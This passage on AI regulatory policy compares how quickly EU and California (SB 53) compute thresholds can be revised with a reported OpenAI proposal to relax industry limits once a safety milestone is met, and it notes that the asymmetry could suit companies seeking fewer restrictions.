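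Some governments can revise compute thresholds faster than others. The European Commission can change its figure without a new act of parliament. California's legislators removed a provision letting the state's Attorney General adjust part of SB 53 by regulation. SB 53 instead requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The limits proposed by OpenAI's Pachocki would change whenever developers reached an agreed safety milestone. But his proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

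A compute threshold has to be lowered as training methods improve, or capable models will fall below it, whereas OpenAI intends to loosen its limits as safeguards improve. A company that wants fewer restrictions would benefit if compute thresholds were revised slowly and limits like OpenAI's were revised quickly.
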